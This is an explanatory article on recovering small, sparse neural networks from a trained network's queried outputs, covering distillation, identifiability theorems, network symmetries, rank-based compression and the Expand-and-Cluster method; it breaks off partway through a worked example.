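# Recovering small, sparse neural networks from a trained network's inputs and outputs

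## The task: copying a network's behaviour with a smaller one

A trained neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a few dozen in laboratory examples to billions in language models. Training sets these numbers automatically, so the finished network comes with no explanation of how it turns inputs into outputs. One way to look for an explanation is to feed the network inputs, record its outputs and, using only this record, search for a much smaller network that gives the same outputs. If the search succeeds, the smaller network has the same behaviour and far fewer parts to inspect.

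One reason to copy a network with a smaller one is to understand it. Another is that engineers want models that run efficiently on small devices. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) give two more reasons in *Expand-and-Cluster*. Neuroscientists would like to infer the wiring of a brain circuit from recordings of its activity, and security researchers want to know whether an outsider could steal a deployed model's weights by querying it.

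### Neurons, weights and logits

A network takes in a list of numbers, x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many neurons it had.

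Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output has the formula

S(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where σ is the activation function, wᵢ holds the weights into neuron i, bᵢ is that neuron's bias, and aᵢ is the weight from it to the output.

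A classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class, so a digit classifier outputs ten. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The network labels the input with the class that has the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability.

### The objective

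The network to be copied is the teacher, T, and the copy is the student, S. An input that the experimenter gives to the teacher in order to record its output is a query. With n queries x₁ to xₙ in hand, the search looks for the student that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (T(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ))² + λ·C(S)

The sum adds up, over all the queries, the squared gap between the teacher's output and the student's. For a classifier, the squared gaps are also summed over all the logits. C(S) measures the student's complexity, for example by its number of neurons. The number λ, zero or larger, is how much extra error is worth accepting to remove one unit of complexity. The teacher T stays fixed. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the same objective more generally, with any measure of mismatch in place of the squared gap and any simple kind of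 model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, in place of the student network.

This formula does not include the right answers to the teacher's original problem, so a student that repeats the teacher's mistakes scores better than one that corrects them.

The absolute value makes a good first example, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, builds a toy problem on it. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

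|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 the first neuron gives 3 and the second 0; for x = −3 they swap. Let this be the teacher, and suppose that training has produced the following student with six hidden neurons:

S(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.25·ReLU(2x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x) + 0.2·ReLU(−2x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.4)

This also equals |x| for every x. The first two neurons add up to ReLU(x), the next two add up to ReLU(−x), and the last two cancel. Someone who saw only the six-neuron formula, with its odd coefficients and its threshold at 0.4, could easily miss that it describes a two-neuron function. Real students have the same redundancy on a larger scale. Martinelli and colleagues show that a student with spare neurons and zero error can contain groups of duplicates, whose output weights add up to that of one teacher neuron, as well as groups that contribute nothing.

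With λ = 0, both networks score exactly 0, so the objective does not favour the simpler one. If C counts hidden neurons and λ is slightly above zero, the six-neuron student scores 6λ and the two-neuron one scores 2λ. But λ can also be too large. For queries spread evenly between −1 and 1, a network with no hidden neurons that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 1/3, so it scores better than the exact two-neuron network once λ exceeds 1/6. The result also depends on the queries. If they are all positive, the single neuron ReLU(x) fits them perfectly but is wrong for every negative number.

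### Few neurons or few connections

A "small" network can be compact or sparse. A compact network has few neurons or parameters, or a short description. A sparse network has few nonzero weights, however many neurons it has. A layer of 50 neurons that each read all of 100 inputs has 5,000 input weights, and so does a layer of 1,000 neurons that each read only five of them. The first layer is more compact, but individual neurons are easier to trace in the second. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) takes the sparse approach, using language models that have many neurons but only a few dozen connections for each.

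C(S) defines which kind of smallness the search optimises for. The number of nonzero weights (the L0 count) measures sparsity directly, but the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty) is easier to minimise, although it only approximates that count.

### What the experimenter can record

Some systems return only a label, which gives limited information about T. For example, doubling every logit changes the teacher's function but none of its labels. Martinelli and colleagues therefore require a classifier's scores, from before or after the softmax, not just the winning class.

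Logits give a real number for every class on every query. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) illustrates the advantage of training on them with three logits of 10, 20 and 30, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student that fits these probabilities can do nearly perfectly by getting the third class right and ignoring the others, while one that fits the logits has to reproduce the gaps between all three. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, so even exact probabilities don't reveal the constant added to all the logits on each query. In Ba and Caruana's experiments, squared error on logits worked better than every alternative they tried.

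An experimenter with still deeper access can read the network's internal activations, which are the values of its hidden neurons as it runs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses this access to connect a sparse language model to an ordinary one through linear maps between their activations. This is easier than working with a black box, and success with activations is no evidence that outputs alone would have been enough.

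*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes distillation in terms of projection. Training compares the student with the teacher on one observable signal over one set of inputs, so a match there does not constrain the student's other signals or its behaviour on other inputs.

### Origins

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, posed nearly the same problem in the mid-1990s, with a decision tree as the student. A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of tests. Programs that grow one from data run short of examples near the bottom, because every test divides the examples that are left. Their algorithm, TREPAN, avoids this shortage by querying the network. Before it picks each test, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests above, records the network's label for each, and considers at least 1,000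 cases. It expands the tree first where the most disagreement with the network remains, and it stops at 15 tests.

On a set of heart-disease records, the trees TREPAN extracted from the networks agreed with them on 94.1% of test cases. The trees classified 81.8% of cases correctly, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for trees that C4.5, a standard program, built directly from the data. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155. Craven and Shavlik wanted trees that people could understand, but they found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted the tests and symbols in each tree and did not test the trees on readers.

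A decade later, the aim had shifted to making models smaller and faster. *Model Compression* (Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) compressed large ensembles (collections of models that predict jointly) into single fast models for uses including hand-held computers and hearing aids. According to Ba and Caruana, the small networks often matched their ensembles with a thousandth of the parameters.

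Ba and Caruana then asked whether a network with a single nonlinear hidden layer could match deeper ones. On a speech-recognition benchmark, such a network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original data. The error rate was 21.6% for a network of about the same size trained on the logits of an ensemble, which itself had an error rate of 18.5%. The smaller network could therefore represent a better function than ordinary training had found for it. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned function is different from the size of the network best suited to learning it. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a small copy, though 12 million parameters are far too many for a person to read. The technique has since become widespread as knowledge distillation, usually with a "temperature" that evens out the teacher's probabilities so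 that the less likely classes count for more.

### Three neighbouring tasks

Ordinary distillation has the same set-up as recovery but a looser standard of success. Its users mostly want a student that does well at the original problem, and agreement with the teacher is a means to that end. Imperfect agreement is therefore often harmless in distillation, but in recovery it is a failure. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, which therefore had the capacity to match it perfectly. When the set of queries was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher on new images, which could happen only because it had failed to copy the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise finds agreement short of 100% in every such experiment, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated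 in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites the same gap between accuracy and agreement in language models.

Pruning starts from the teacher's own weights and deletes those that matter least, accepting some loss of performance for a smaller network. A black-box search has no access to those weights, but it may still use pruning by training an oversized student and then cutting it down. Martinelli and colleagues warn against tolerating any error in this case, because a student with a small error may approximate the teacher well and still have different weights.

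Circuit finding examines a network's internals. A circuit is the part of a network that suffices for one behaviour, and researchers find it by removing components and checking how the behaviour changes. One example from OpenAI is a circuit that closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The student here has to reproduce everything the teacher does on the chosen inputs, rather than a single behaviour.

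### Same outputs, different steps

Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. Stanton and colleagues measure it for classifiers by the share of inputs on which both give the same label, and by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their predicted probabilities across all labels differ. Label agreement can be high even if neither model learned from the other, because two models that are right on 75% and 95% of the same inputs must agree on at least 70% of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distil a second student from an unrelated teacher, and check whether the first student matches its own teacher more closely than the second student matches that same teacher.

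Functional equivalence is the strictest standard, requiring the student and teacher to give identical outputs on every input in a stated domain. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" when it meets this standard. Mechanistic faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which the student's internal steps match the teacher's. Olah illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, which all put a list in order but use different procedures.

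The absolute value shows how the two come apart. Give the student a direct connection from input to output, alongside its hidden layer, and it can compute

|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x

This student's outputs match the teacher's for every x, but the teacher has a neuron for negative numbers and the student has none. Removing that neuron from the teacher leaves ReLU(x), which is still right for positive inputs but gives 0 for negative ones. No single deletion in the student has that effect, because removing its neuron leaves −x and removing its direct connection leaves 2·ReLU(x). The student is also smaller, with one hidden neuron against two and three weights against four, so a penalty on size would favour it over an exact copy of the teacher. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model whose true workings were known, where the replacement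 turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour.

Much of this work rests on the hope that a small copy will explain the large original. Stanton and colleagues think that moving what a large model has learned into a simpler, readable one could have "extraordinary scientific consequences", provided that fidelity is high. Vidal and Ferry relay a caution from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a long-standing critic of after-the-fact explanations, that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. Experiments can test the hope by checking whether people can read a small network that reproduces a teacher's outputs, and whether what they read there is true of the teacher. The second question is easiest to answer with planted networks, which are teachers whose weights the experimenter chose, because the right answer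 is known beforehand only in those cases.

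## When outputs determine the weights

Comparing a recovered network with a planted one, weight by weight, makes sense only if the outputs determine the weights, which they never do completely. Every ordinary network has symmetries, which are changes to its weights that leave its output the same for every input, so no query can detect them. Some networks have only a few harmless symmetries. In others, whole groups of neurons can vary freely, so two students with identical behaviour can have very different weights.

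### Reordering, flipping and rescaling

Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in a sum. A layer of 10 neurons therefore has 3,628,800 orderings that produce the same outputs.

Other symmetries come from the activation function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's input weights, bias and output weight leaves the function unchanged. For example, 3tanh(2x + 1) equals −3tanh(−2x − 1). Each of the 10 neurons can be reversed independently, which brings the number of equivalent networks to about 3.7 billion. ReLU lacks this symmetry, but you can divide a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number and multiply its output weight by the same number, so 3ReLU(2x + 4) equals 6ReLU(x + 2). The equivalent ReLU networks therefore form a continuum.

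An experimenter can easily account for these symmetries by putting every neuron into a standard form, for example by scaling its input weights to length 1, and then matching the neurons of the two networks regardless of their order. Theorists call a network identifiable if every network with the same design and function differs from it only in the order of its neurons and by the flips or rescalings that its activation function allows.

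### Redundant neurons

A student with more neurons than the function needs can match the teacher in more ways. Duplicate neurons can add up to one teacher neuron, and others can cancel out, as in the six-neuron version of |x|. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions a student with zero error has no other kinds of extra neurons. Martinelli and colleagues extended the list to neurons with biases and to the common activation functions, adding constant neurons and groups of neurons that sum to a linear function.

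| Type | Example | What it adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 2tanh(x) + 1.5tanh(x) | 3.5tanh(x), the same as one neuron |
| Zero | 4tanh(2x + 1) − 4tanh(2x + 1) | Nothing |
| Constant | 5tanh(0·x + 1) | About 3.81 for every input |
| Linear | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x, a straight line |

Linear groups can form whenever the activation function is the sum of a straight line and an even function (one with the same value at z and −z). ReLU qualifies because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and so do the smooth variants softplus, GELU and SiLU. With such a function, a student neuron's input weights can be the negative of the teacher neuron's. For ReLU, this works because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, and a linear group can add back the missing z. Martinelli and colleagues conclude that a zero-error student preserves each teacher neuron's input weights only up to sign, scale or both, depending on the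 activation function.

The proof by Şimşek and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, inputs that range over the whole input space, and a smooth activation function with no symmetry around zero. Tanh, ReLU and the standard sigmoid all fail the activation condition, so the researchers tested the result on a function they built by adding a softplus and a sigmoid. They trained 50 student networks, each with ten hidden neurons, on a teacher network with four. All 50 reached an error below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose outputs cancelled out.

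Spare neurons also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. Suppose one neuron in a student has an output weight of zero. Its input weights then have no effect, so they can change gradually until they match those of a working neuron. The working neuron's output weight can then be transferred gradually to the spare one, keeping their sum constant, until the two have exchanged roles. Repeating this reorders the neurons without ever changing the network's output. Şimşek and colleagues show that one extra neuron is enough to connect all the reorderings of a minimal one-hidden-layer network into one continuous set.

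*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves a similar result for tanh. If half of the neurons are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments links any two networks of the same size that compute the same function. Training can stop at any of these equivalent networks, so we can't reliably infer the teacher's weights from an oversized student's without first removing the redundancy.

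### The classical result for tanh networks

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann settled exactly when a tanh network with one hidden layer has redundant neurons. With one input x and h hidden neurons, the network computes

f(x) = d + a₁tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕtanh(bₕx + cₕ)

It is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A neuron has an output weight of zero (aᵢ = 0).
- A neuron has an input weight of zero (bᵢ = 0).
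- Two neurons have the same input weight and the same bias.
- Two neurons have input weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Sussmann proved that a network is reducible if and only if a smaller network can compute the same function. Two irreducible networks that agree on every input must have the same number of neurons and can differ only by reordering and sign flips. The result also holds with several inputs and outputs.

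This theorem is very useful in the search for small copies. If the teacher is an irreducible tanh network, the smallest student of the same kind that matches its outputs exactly has the same neurons as the teacher, so it is also mechanistically faithful. This guarantee requires the student to be of the same kind as the teacher. The one-neuron copy of |x| differed internally from its teacher, but it had a direct connection from input to output that the teacher lacked.

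Randomly chosen weights almost never meet any of Sussmann's conditions exactly. But trained weights are not chosen at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour reducible networks because they are simple solutions.

In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), Fefferman and Markel extended uniqueness to tanh networks with any number of layers. Their theorem excludes networks with zero weights, zero biases, biases of equal absolute value within a layer, or certain simple ratios between the weights that leave a neuron. For all other networks, the outputs determine the number of layers, their widths, and the weights.

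The proof lets the input be a complex number. Tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points on the imaginary axis, so each first-layer neuron has its own row of evenly spaced infinities, whose spacing and position give its weight and bias up to sign. The infinities of the next layer's neurons pile up around each of these points, and those of the layer after that pile up around them. Counting the levels gives the depth. Ordinary queries cannot locate such points, so the proof shows what the outputs determine but gives no practical way to find it. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2021), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, later solved the tanh case in full generality, settling a problem Fefferman had left open.

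### Rank and exact compression

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, turns Sussmann's conditions into a procedure for shrinking a network. The rank of a network is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute the same function. For one-hidden-layer tanh networks, a three-step algorithm finds it:

1. Remove every neuron whose input weight is zero. Such a neuron outputs the constant a·tanh(c), so add that constant to the output bias.
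2. Flip signs where necessary to make every remaining input weight positive. Then merge all neurons that have the same input weight and bias into one, and add up their output weights.
3. Remove every merged neuron whose output weight is now zero.

Take this network of five hidden neurons:

f(x) = 2tanh(x) + 3tanh(−x) + 4tanh(2x + 1) − 4tanh(2x + 1) + 5tanh(1)

The last term is a neuron with an input weight of 0 and a bias of 1. Step 1 removes it and adds 5 × 0.7616, or about 3.81, to the output bias. In step 2, a sign flip turns 3tanh(−x) into −3tanh(x), which merges with 2tanh(x) to give −tanh(x). The two neurons with input weight 2 and bias 1 merge into one with an output weight of 4 − 4 = 0, and step 3 removes it. The result has a single hidden neuron:

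f(x) = −tanh(x) + 3.81

None of the five neurons started with an output weight of zero, which is why the check for zero output weights comes after the merging. The remaining neuron meets none of Sussmann's conditions, so the rank is 1 and no smaller network computes exactly the same function.

The algorithm spends most of its time sorting, so it stays fast for large networks. A similar procedure tests whether two networks are functionally equivalent. It reduces each network to a list of neurons in a standard order, and the two networks agree on every input exactly when their lists match.

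### Proximate rank

A trained student rarely has two neurons with exactly the same weights, so exact compression may remove nothing. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank achievable by changing each weight and bias by at most a small amount ε. Suppose three neurons have the same bias, output weights of 1, and input weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their rank is 3 because no two are identical. With ε = 0.1, the input weights 1.0 and 1.2 can both change to 1.1, so the proximate rank is 1.

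A quick method gives an upper bound by following the three compression steps but treating values near zero as zero and nearly equal values as equal. To form groups, it goes through the neurons in order. Each neuron joins an existing group if it is within ε of the neuron that started that group, and otherwise starts a new one. In the example, the method groups 1.0 with 1.1, but 1.2 is too far from 1.0 to join them, so it returns 2. If it had started with 1.1, it would have returned the correct answer.

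No known method finds the best grouping quickly in every case. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete. In the proof, each neuron's input weight and bias are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Merging neurons within the tolerance then means covering all the points with r squares of side 2ε. For any formula built from true-or-false variables, one can lay out points like the wiring of a circuit so that a small enough cover exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem, so the covering problem is hard too.

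The proof turns the points into a network by shifting them until every input weight and bias is at least 2ε and setting every output weight to 2ε. No neuron can then vanish or cancel another within the tolerance, so merging is the only way to lower the rank. A fast, exact test of proximate rank would therefore give a fast way to solve the covering problem and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

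The hardness result applies to the worst case, and its proof uses networks built to be difficult. Farrugia-Roberts points out that k-means clustering is just as hard in theory, yet simple methods often do it well. An upper bound on the proximate rank is also useful even without the exact value, since a low bound proves that a much smaller network lies nearby. A high proximate rank doesn't rule out a smaller network with similar outputs, because that network could have very different weights. Nobody has established how low the proximate rank of trained networks usually is. It is encouraging that Casper and colleagues found in 2021 that many neurons in trained networks had weak or closely correlated outputs, and could be removed or merged with little effect on performance.

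### Reading a ReLU network from its bends

The output of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where a neuron switches on or off. With one input, 6ReLU(x − 2) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. A plot of the outputs shows the switching point and the change in slope. Because of the rescaling symmetry, 3ReLU(2x − 4) has the same plot. The crease alone also doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, because 6ReLU(2 − x) has the same change in slope at the same point.

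With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane, called its crease. A second-layer neuron receives its inputs through the first layer, so its crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer neuron's crease. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) proves that, under a mild assumption and apart from exceptional cases, a neuron's crease bends exactly where it crosses the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer. So if one of two creases bends where they cross, it belongs to the deeper neuron. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons, because it depends on how much the deeper neuron's input changes when the earlier one switches off.

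The algorithm uses only queries to the network. It searches along straight lines through the input space for points where the slope changes, and fits a flat surface to the crease around each point. If the crease still lies on that surface far from the point, it belongs to a first-layer neuron, and the surface's equation gives that neuron's input weights and bias up to scale and sign. Otherwise, the algorithm follows the crease from one crossing to the next and works out the weights layer by layer. It determines each layer's missing signs when it reaches the next layer.

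Full recovery requires that the formula for the output change whenever a neuron switches on or off, that each neuron's crease be in one piece, and that the creases of any two connected neurons cross. In experiments on small networks, including digit classifiers with 784 inputs, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, except for a small fraction of the weights.

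Rolnick and Kording add that ordinary training on the original network's outputs completely fails to recover its weights, even when the new network has the original's architecture. Martinelli and colleagues overcome this by training new networks that are larger than the original.

### What deep ReLU networks hide

Some creases never reach the output. For example:

ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − 3) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2) = ReLU(x − 2)

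The inner neuron switches at −1 in the first formula and at 0 in the second. In both, the outer neuron stays off until x reaches 2, so no query can show where the inner neuron switches.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists this kind of erasure as one of four sources of hidden symmetry, meaning any symmetry beyond reordering and rescaling. A neuron may also stay off for every input, so its weights can vary without changing the function. Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. Finally, all of a layer's outputs may lie on a lower-dimensional flat slice of its output space. The switching surface of a neuron in the next layer can then tilt without changing the function, as long as it crosses that slice in the same place.

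To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues used the functional dimension, which counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. Its maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. A lower value suggests hidden symmetries. The team drew 5,000 random sets of weights for each architecture, with the input and all hidden layers equally wide. With four layers of weights, 25% of networks reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, the shares fell to only 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were untrained, and the method can underestimate the dimension.

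Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the outputs determine the weights up to reordering and rescaling for a whole region of weight settings. They also found regions where no narrower version of the network can compute the same function, but the weights can vary continuously without changing it. Sussmann's theorem rules this out for tanh networks with one hidden layer. For deep ReLU networks, shrinking a student to the smallest size that can match the teacher exactly therefore does not guarantee that it has the teacher's weights.

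Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a complete test for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. Apart from exceptional weights, such a network is identifiable unless the second layer's weights and biases have one of these sign patterns:

- A neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
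- A neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off and acts as a straight line.
- Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all other weights and biases are negative. This hides the first-layer neuron's crease, as in the example with ReLU(x − 2).

Such patterns become rare as the layers widen. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the paper's bounds imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings in a ball around zero are identifiable.

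For the same class of networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks compute the same function. Deeper networks are harder to analyse because checking each pair of consecutive layers is not enough. The team constructed a network with three hidden layers in which each such pair is identifiable but the three together are not.

### From every input to a finite sample

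These uniqueness theorems assume that the function is known on every input, or at least throughout a region. An experimenter has only a finite list of queries, and any such list leaves gaps. Suppose that the queries to a one-input network are 0.2 apart, at 0.4, 0.6 and so on, and that a student matches the teacher exactly. Now add three neurons to it:

1000·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.6)

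Their sum is zero except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it forms a spike of height 100. The enlarged student still matches the teacher on every query, but it is wrong by 100 at x = 0.5.

A limit on the number of neurons can exclude such spikes, but the data may still leave some weights undetermined. If a corner pixel is black in every image, its weights always multiply zero and could have any value. Martinelli and colleagues describe "off-bound" neurons, whose switching point lies outside the range of the data. Within that range, such a neuron's output is often constant or a straight line, so the data barely constrain where it switches.

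The number of queries also limits what can be recovered. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, ten hidden ReLU neurons and ten outputs has 7,960 weights and biases. Rescaling the hidden neurons accounts for ten degrees of freedom, which leaves 7,950 unknowns. Each query returns ten logits, so fewer than 795 queries give too few numbers to determine the weights.

*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) distinguishes several guarantees that a finite sample might provide. Global identifiability means that no other network of the same architecture matches the teacher on the sample, apart from reordered and rescaled copies. Local identifiability rules out only such networks whose weights are close to the teacher's. Inverse stability is stronger than either because it requires networks with similar outputs to have similar weights.

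Inverse stability can fail even in a network with one hidden neuron. Over inputs from −1 to 1, 100tanh(0.01x) and 1000tanh(0.001x) differ by less than 0.00004, because both are nearly equal to x. By Sussmann's theorem, exact outputs on all inputs would distinguish the two networks, but with a small measurement error, an experimenter could not tell whether the output weight is 100 or 1,000.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give tests for whether a particular ReLU network is locally identifiable from a particular sample, which can be done by computing the rank of a matrix. Passing the local test does not rule out a network with quite different weights that fits the sample equally well. In 2022 they knew of no algorithm that fully recovers a deep ReLU network from a finite sample, though there were methods for networks with one hidden layer and, if the weights are sparse, for the first layer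 of a deep network.

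## Training oversized students and merging their neurons

The simplest way to recover a teacher's weights from a finite list of queries is to train a student of the same size on them. If the student matched the teacher perfectly on enough inputs, it would normally have the teacher's weights, up to the harmless symmetries. But training often stops before the student matches the teacher. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 students with four hidden neurons each on 30,000 queries to a four-neuron teacher, and none matched it. They then trained students with 8, 16 and 32 neurons on the same teacher and recovered it exactly by merging the students' redundant neurons.

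### Why a student of the teacher's size gets stuck

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It can stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the error even though a large one would. Suppose that both neurons of a two-neuron student have come to match the same neuron of a two-neuron teacher. Turning either of them towards the unmatched teacher neuron would at first increase the error, so gradient descent leaves both where they are.

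In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) found this trap in two-neuron ReLU networks whose output weights have opposite signs. They call it an interior minimum because every student neuron still switches on or off within the range of the queries. In an out-of-bounds minimum, at least one neuron's switching point has moved outside that range. If a ReLU neuron is off for every query, small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't update them.

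A student neuron can become inactive on every query if its output weight starts with the wrong sign. For example, if the teacher's neuron raises the output and the student's neuron starts with a negative output weight, training can reduce the error by switching the student's neuron off on more and more queries. In experiments with one teacher neuron and one student neuron, no student that started with the wrong sign matched the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues got more students to succeed by making the output weights learn faster and the hidden biases learn more slowly, which gives the sign time to change before the neuron becomes inactive on every query. Switching to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not help.

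Some students that look stuck are still improving extremely slowly. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes training runs in which two neurons become nearly identical while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. For example, 1000tanh(x + 0.001) − 1000tanh(x) is almost exactly the slope of tanh at x, a bump-shaped function that no single tanh neuron can produce. Larger output weights and a smaller gap between the neurons would bring the pair closer to that function, so the weights keep growing.

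How often students get stuck depends heavily on the teacher. With four inputs and four ReLU neurons, 1,208 of 1,500 same-size students succeeded when the teachers' neurons pointed in directions as different as possible, and 812 of 1,500 when they pointed in nearly the same direction. With two inputs and 16 neurons, only 41 of 858 completed runs succeeded, counting all the types of teacher that Sandbrink and colleagues tried. The result of 0 out of 20 is not typical of all four-neuron teachers, because Martinelli and colleagues built theirs to be difficult, with outputs that form checkerboard-like patterns and neurons that often switch along parallel lines.

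### Why extra neurons help

Martinelli and colleagues compared same-size and oversized students, using equal compute for each group and a teacher with 16 inputs and four hidden neurons. Two of the 1,024 students of the teacher's size matched it, as did 72 of the 128 students eight times as wide.

Şimşek and colleagues explain part of this advantage by counting sticking points and exact solutions. If one neuron of a stuck network is split into two copies that divide its output weight between them, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. Every sticking point of a small network therefore produces whole families of them in a larger one. Spare neurons also multiply the exact solutions, because there are more ways to duplicate the teacher's neurons or make the remaining ones cancel out. The families of sticking points outnumber the families of exact solutions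 when the student has only a few spare neurons, but the reverse is true when it has many. According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the change happens at about 1.5 times the teacher's width, whatever the teacher's weights are.

The count doesn't include how likely training is to reach each kind of point, so Martinelli and colleagues call it a static view and tested it by experiment. Sandbrink and colleagues found that students were more likely to succeed when their neurons happened to start close to the teacher's. A wider student has more neurons that might start close to any given teacher neuron.

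*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses what happens when several student neurons start near the same teacher neuron, with the same direction and the same effect on the output. Because of the rescaling symmetry, a ReLU neuron's strength can lie mostly in its input weights or mostly in its output weight. If all the duplicates divide their strength the same way, they end up contributing equally to reproducing the teacher neuron. But if one has the opposite imbalance from the rest, it can end up reproducing the teacher neuron alone while the others shrink to zero. Oversized students with identical outputs can therefore have very different sets of leftover neurons.

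### The steps of Expand-and-Cluster

Expand-and-Cluster, the method of Martinelli and colleagues, trains several oversized students and keeps the neurons that they have in common. Since a student with zero error contains every teacher neuron, the teacher's neurons recur across students that start from different random weights, while the redundant ones mostly do not. The method has seven steps:

1. Briefly train students of increasing width, and choose a width at which the error comes close to zero.
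2. Train N students of that width on the same queries, each from a different random start, to the lowest error possible.
3. Collect the input weights of all the first-layer neurons in all N students, and group similar ones into clusters.
4. Discard the clusters that are too small or whose members point in different directions. Merge each remaining cluster into one neuron.
5. Add back any straight-line part of the function that the merging removed.
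6. Freeze the recovered layer, feed its outputs to a new set of N students that have one layer fewer, and repeat until every hidden layer is done.
7. Fine-tune all the weights of the recovered network on the queries.

As an illustration, take a teacher with two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose input weights are (1, 2) and (3, −1). Three students, each with four hidden neurons, might end up with these input weights:

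| Student | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.01, 1.99) | (0.99, 2.01) | (3.00, −1.01) | (−0.4, 2.7) |
| B | (1.00, 2.00) | (2.99, −1.00) | (3.01, −1.00) | (1.6, 0.2) |
| C | (1.00, 2.01) | (3.00, −0.99) | (−2.2, −1.3) | (−2.2, −1.3) |

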